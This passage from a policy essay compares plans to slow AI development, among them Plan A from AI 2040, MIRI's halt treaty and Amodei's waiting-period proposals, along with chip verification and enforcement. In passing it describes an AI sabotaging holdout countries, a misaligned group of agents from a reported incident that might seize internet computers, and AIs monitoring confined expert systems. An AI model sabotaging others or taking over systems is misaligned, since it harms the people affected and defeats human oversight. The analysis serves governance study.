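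AI can negotiate with many parties at once, and two countries might trust a jointly designed AI to enforce a promise that neither would believe from the other's politicians. But competitors would also have capable AI, which would speed up their research and advise them on how to avoid being slowed down. Another government might also refuse to deal with a foreign superintelligence because it was so persuasive, and skill at negotiation would not give the AI authority over anyone who had not accepted it.

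Some opportunities to coordinate may also disappear before the trusted systems arrive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people cannot always leave the challenges of rapid AI progress to future AI, partly because some opportunities to act end early. Two countries that each think they have an even chance of winning the race might agree now to share power afterwards. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign, and its superintelligence would be working for the country that gains most from refusing.

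Handoff would then leave the leading country's AI in a stronger position but with fewer willing partners. If persuasion and bargaining failed, the AI might well advise its users to sabotage the holdouts, or do so itself if the users had already handed over the decision. Before the handoff, people who want to rule out a pivotal act would have to do so and decide how the AI should respond if a holdout refused to stop.

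## Agreements to slow development before alignment is solved

Two countries in a close race have more reason to sign an agreement now than after one of them has built a superintelligence. People who think coordination must come first also argue that alignment research may take longer than any developer's lead lasts, and that once the research succeeds, somebody with authority over every developer has to make them use the result. An agreement to slow AI development could give researchers more time, and the inspectors who check that nobody is training a forbidden system could also check whether developers are using an alignment method.

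A slowdown that covered only some developers would not last long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to extend to every country.

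### How much time political will can buy

The time available for safety work depends on who is willing to slow down. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a series of plans that need less and less political will:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
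| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, the length of its lead |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none |

Only Plan A gives anyone authority over developers in other countries. Under Plan B, the American government could make its own companies adopt an alignment method, but foreign developers could still refuse. Under Plan C, the company uses its lead to work on alignment, which leaves little time to deal with competitors, and it hands the work to AI quickly, even if the result is what Greenblatt calls "janky". The team in Plan D has only a small share of its company's computing power and no say over when the company releases its systems.

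### The deal in *AI 2040*

In July 2026 Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and four others published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed version of the most ambitious plan. Like *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but it describes a course of events they recommend and do not expect. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project.

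Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions, but that other countries follow their own interests and cheat when that benefits them. China has a reason to sign because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to verify the other's compliance itself.

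The plan relies on both countries keeping track of AI chips. Only a few companies can design these chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory to the buyer. Investigators could find most existing chips because they are in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, and could trace many of the others through customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors check the equipment that monitors what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one to two years to get ready. In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the hardware at under $10 billion, and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1% to 1%.

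Each country keeps regulating its own companies, which continue to train and sell AI. The two governments set a limit on the systems' capabilities and raise it together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Developers keep these systems in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them for suspicious behaviour. Billions of copies of these systems then work on alignment.

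Plan A therefore includes automated alignment research much like the kind Leike proposed. But under Plan A the deal is already in force when the research begins, so no careless competitor is a few months away from overtaking the people doing it.

### What the terms would do for adoption

The verified deal would require companies to adopt an alignment method to use chips. A company would need a licensed data centre to train a powerful model, and the auditors could find out what it was doing there. To avoid the method, it would have to work secretly on hidden chips, which is far harder than rejecting a competitor's advice.

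The shared ceiling would also lower the alignment tax. A company that took months to test its system would lose much less from the delay, because its competitors could not exceed the ceiling in the meantime.

Another term requires companies to publish all their AI research. Alignment methods would then reach every developer, and there would be little reason to steal algorithms. But the companies would also publish advances in capability, which a covert project could use. Some readers of the scenario fear that somebody will publish an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI would need too little hardware for chip inspectors to notice. In the scenario, governments try to make most progress come from larger training runs, and companies have less reason to look for discoveries they cannot keep secret. This might slow the search for better algorithms, but a company could still profit from being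 the first to use one.

*AI 2040* also lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would make universal adoption less likely if each company decided for itself, but not if the auditors held them all to the same rule. *AI 2040* proposes having many developers at the frontier to avoid a situation in which a single leader with aligned AI controls the world's only superintelligences for some months. But if enforcement failed, dozens of companies would be close to superintelligence instead of a handful.

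The last term is what *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the other's AI data centres. A government that openly broke the deal could lose the chips it needed to benefit from doing so. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the proposal is to build Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and objects that this could make a crisis more dangerous. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait, because enough of the missiles would survive a first strike. A country that expected to lose its data centres might hurry to use them, or strike first because of a false alarm.

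### Hidden chips and the decline of the deal

Even if investigators find 98.5% of the chips, a government could still run a secret project with the other 1.5%. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

In *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, Larsen (2026) gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a secret project with 1.5% of the chips its country could have used openly would need roughly 26 years to do what would take a year with all of them, with a range of 10 to 44 years.

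That calculation leaves out what the covert project could get from others by using the published research, stealing the weights of a better model, or training its own model on a better model's answers. Larsen writes that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and is still very uncertain. The scenario assumes that the countries soon become confident that they can prevent theft, and so start building more capable systems again in January 2030. Without that confidence, they could stay paused, but they would eventually have to agree on whether theft was possible.

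Friedman reports that the authors individually give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.3% a year, and the deal would have a 72% chance of surviving intact for five years, 52% for ten and 27% for twenty.

The history of arms control partly supports this pessimism. Alexander points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Improving technology also limits how long an agreement can work, because once university hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, nobody can verify that no one is doing it. For these reasons, Plan A aims to finish within about a decade.

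Tom Davidson of Forethought has criticised the plan for piling up "dry tinder". The deal lets the world build a great many chips but restricts their use for research on more capable AI. If it broke down, companies could switch all those chips to that research at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had signed. Larsen suggests working out a version that limits the number of chips more tightly, which would also be easier to enforce.

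### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop the advance towards superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft treaty would prohibit training any AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could still use existing AI and develop specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

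Like Plan A, the treaty would rely mainly on chips for verification, but its rules would cover much smaller computers. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would search for unreported clusters by tracing the supply chain, measuring electricity use, listening to whistleblowers and inspecting sites at short notice. Under the procedure in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run on site.

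Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do more after three years than 16 could at the start. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

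The treaty and Plan A take almost opposite approaches to research. The treaty would stop researchers from making certain discoveries, while Plan A would make them publish whatever they found. Restricting research burdens scientists much more, but it does more to keep dangerous AI expensive.

In 2022 Yudkowsky thought restraint would only postpone the danger unless progress in both hardware and software halted worldwide. MIRI's treaty is an attempt to design such a halt. His argument about the spread of capability has changed less than his view of what to attempt. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers example wording that major governments could adopt if they recognised the danger.

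A halt would still need force as a last resort. The treaty starts with sanctions and visa bans, but MIRI explains that it also permits narrowly targeted cyber or military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. An attack on a data centre would do what a pivotal act does, but governments would have announced the rule in advance, and an executive council, at first the United States and China, would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but the others could use those months to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

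The treaty has no end date, though members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They think meeting these conditions might take decades. At the rate of decline that the AI Futures Project expects for its own deal, a treaty would have only about a one in four chance of lasting twenty years, though nobody has much basis for such a figure.

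The two groups disagree most about what to do with the time. Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than today, but they call relying on it an "irresponsible gamble" because early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They also want to stop before dangerous systems exist, because inspectors would otherwise have to control how people run such systems as well as how they train them. Plan A accepts that extra burden. It is the better plan if people can keep AI that matches top human experts confined and still get honest alignment research from it. Otherwise, the world would have built dangerous systems for little benefit.

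### The petition of July 2026

No government has agreed to either plan, but slowing down gained support inside AI companies during 2026. In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

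The statement soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they do not want a pause but want the option of one later.

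Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the petition, although his own chief scientist had signed it. He responded the same day that predicting doom and centralising control of AI was more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on the petition.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. If the comparison is exact, inspection alone would not produce a slowdown, because a company that knew its competitors had slowed would still gain by racing ahead. The threat of a penalty would also be needed. But some companies may prefer to slow down if everyone else does, and race only because they cannot be sure the others will. Reliable inspection might be enough for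 them. The signatories' public statements suggest that their companies have this preference, though a company that intended to cheat would have reason to make the same statements.

### Amodei's proposals and the reply

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development: AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet. He thought that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

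He thought differently about the pause others had called for in 2023. Models then could not deceive or scheme in any serious way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He wrote that there is a great deal to learn from today's models. This argument favors slowing down late, when each month of research is most valuable. It conflicts with MIRI's argument for stopping early, before dangerous systems exist and while there are fewer chips to find.

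Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it with about the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The evaluators matter most for adoption, because they could check how a company trained its models.

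Elon Musk and Sam Altman responded favourably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently in the lead. The leading company has an interest in rules that keep every company in its current position, even if its concern is sincere.

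In November Amodei proposed legislation that would answer part of this criticism by moving decisions to government. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still rejected a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Alongside the proposals, he announced the 14-day version of the waiting period and the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run.

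The AI Futures Project welcomed most of this but thought it far too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would not provide enough time and an international deal is probably necessary. The project wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, while governments negotiate either Plan A or a full halt. If China refused and was determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

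Lifland's team also modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The team generously assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. The delay is short because companies would continue their research with the best AI model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the one on hold. Gould and Bostock compare the 126 days with the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. If longer waits had proportional effects, companies would have to wait about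 six months after each new model to delay superintelligence by a year. But Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait, and a company used to waiting two months might find a longer wait easier to accept. Both analyses rest on one forecasting model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

### Objections to stopping

Amodei objects to a halt mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In an essay about the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not waste it. Supporters of a treaty reply that a verified halt would bind China too, so China would not gain the lead. The United States would still lose its own lead, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal but think is worth accepting to avoid a race that could kill everyone.

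Friedman argues that what each side would have to give up would prevent a deal. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is unlikely to accept. A deal that preserved America's lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better inspection does not solve this problem, because the two sides disagree about who should end up ahead. Chinese leaders might also fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect.

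Both sides might accept a loss of relative power if they thought the alternative was bad enough. Suppose a government values a deal at 60, and a race at 100 if it wins, 20 if it loses and 0 if everyone loses control of the AI. If it expects to win the race 70% of the time and sees no danger of losing control, racing is worth 76 and it refuses the deal. If it sees a 30% chance of losing control, and the same odds of winning otherwise, racing is worth only about 53 and it signs. Both plans in effect depend on governments coming to see the danger this way. Friedman thinks that even frightened governments could fail to agree, since they would still have to persuade legislatures, courts, companies and allies such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control parts of the chip supply chain.

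He also doubts that the inspection system could be ready in about three years. The AI Futures Project itself says that work on many essential parts has not started or is not on track. He prefers to begin with narrow steps, such as crisis hotlines, notice of large training runs and limited inspections of civilian data centres. The treaty's supporters do not object to this as a start. MIRI describes a staged path that begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and only later moves to verified limits on training. Some of the early steps may now be under way, although they do not limit what anyone may train. A September column in the Jewish World Review noted that the two countries had agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after two years without any. Amodei's November essay praises the White House for moving to set up an incident hotline with China.

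A halt would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before researchers found a cure. Alexander takes such delays seriously, and adds that nuclear war and engineered diseases remain possible while people wait for AI that might help prevent them. He therefore thinks a slowdown should last decades at most. He also expects enormous benefits from the expert-level systems that Plan A allows, including a cure for cancer by 2035. MIRI's treaty would not allow such systems, so it could delay medical progress much more, though it would permit specialised AI for medicine.

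Other critics worry about the power enforcement would give governments. Inspectors who track every large group of chips and question researchers about their work could be used for repression. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but consider the alternative worse. They expect that if a company built an aligned superintelligence in the current race, between one and ten people might control it. This argument is strong when the alternative is an unregulated race, but weaker when the alternative is the kind of domestic law Amodei proposes, which would need less surveillance than a worldwide ban on certain research.

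### What remains when a slowdown ends

If a slowdown ends because researchers have solved alignment, every developer would still have to use the solution. By then chips would probably be cheaper, and under Plan A dozens of companies would know how to build very advanced AI. If governments dismissed the inspectors as soon as a method existed, more developers could be in a position to refuse it than when the deal began. Enforcement therefore has to continue after the research is finished.

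In *AI 2040*, AIs eventually take over enforcement. Around 2040, once people are very confident that their AI systems are aligned, they give those systems final control over nuclear weapons and the other means by which one country could wreck the agreement. Human governments continue to decide ordinary policy. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the world need not hurry after this, and could wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs advised it. This handoff follows years of open research that rival countries can check, whereas the officials in *AI 2027* had months. The conditions in MIRI's treaty leave room for a single monitored project to build superintelligence instead. Other developers would then have no method to adopt, but somebody would still have to stop them from starting their own projects.

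If the deal collapses before anyone has solved alignment, the race would resume from a different starting point. After several years of Plan A, there would be expert-level AI, huge data centres and published algorithms in many countries, so superintelligence might be only months away. Alignment research would also have advanced a long way, and every developer could read the results. Under MIRI's treaty, developers would be further from superintelligence, but alignment researchers would have spent those years studying models not much stronger than today's.

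The two plans would also leave a covert project in different positions. Suppose a government had hidden 100,000 chips for ten years. Under Plan A, its system would probably be far behind the ones everyone else was using, and aligned AI might help contain it. After a full halt, the same project could be the most advanced in the world when the treaty ended.
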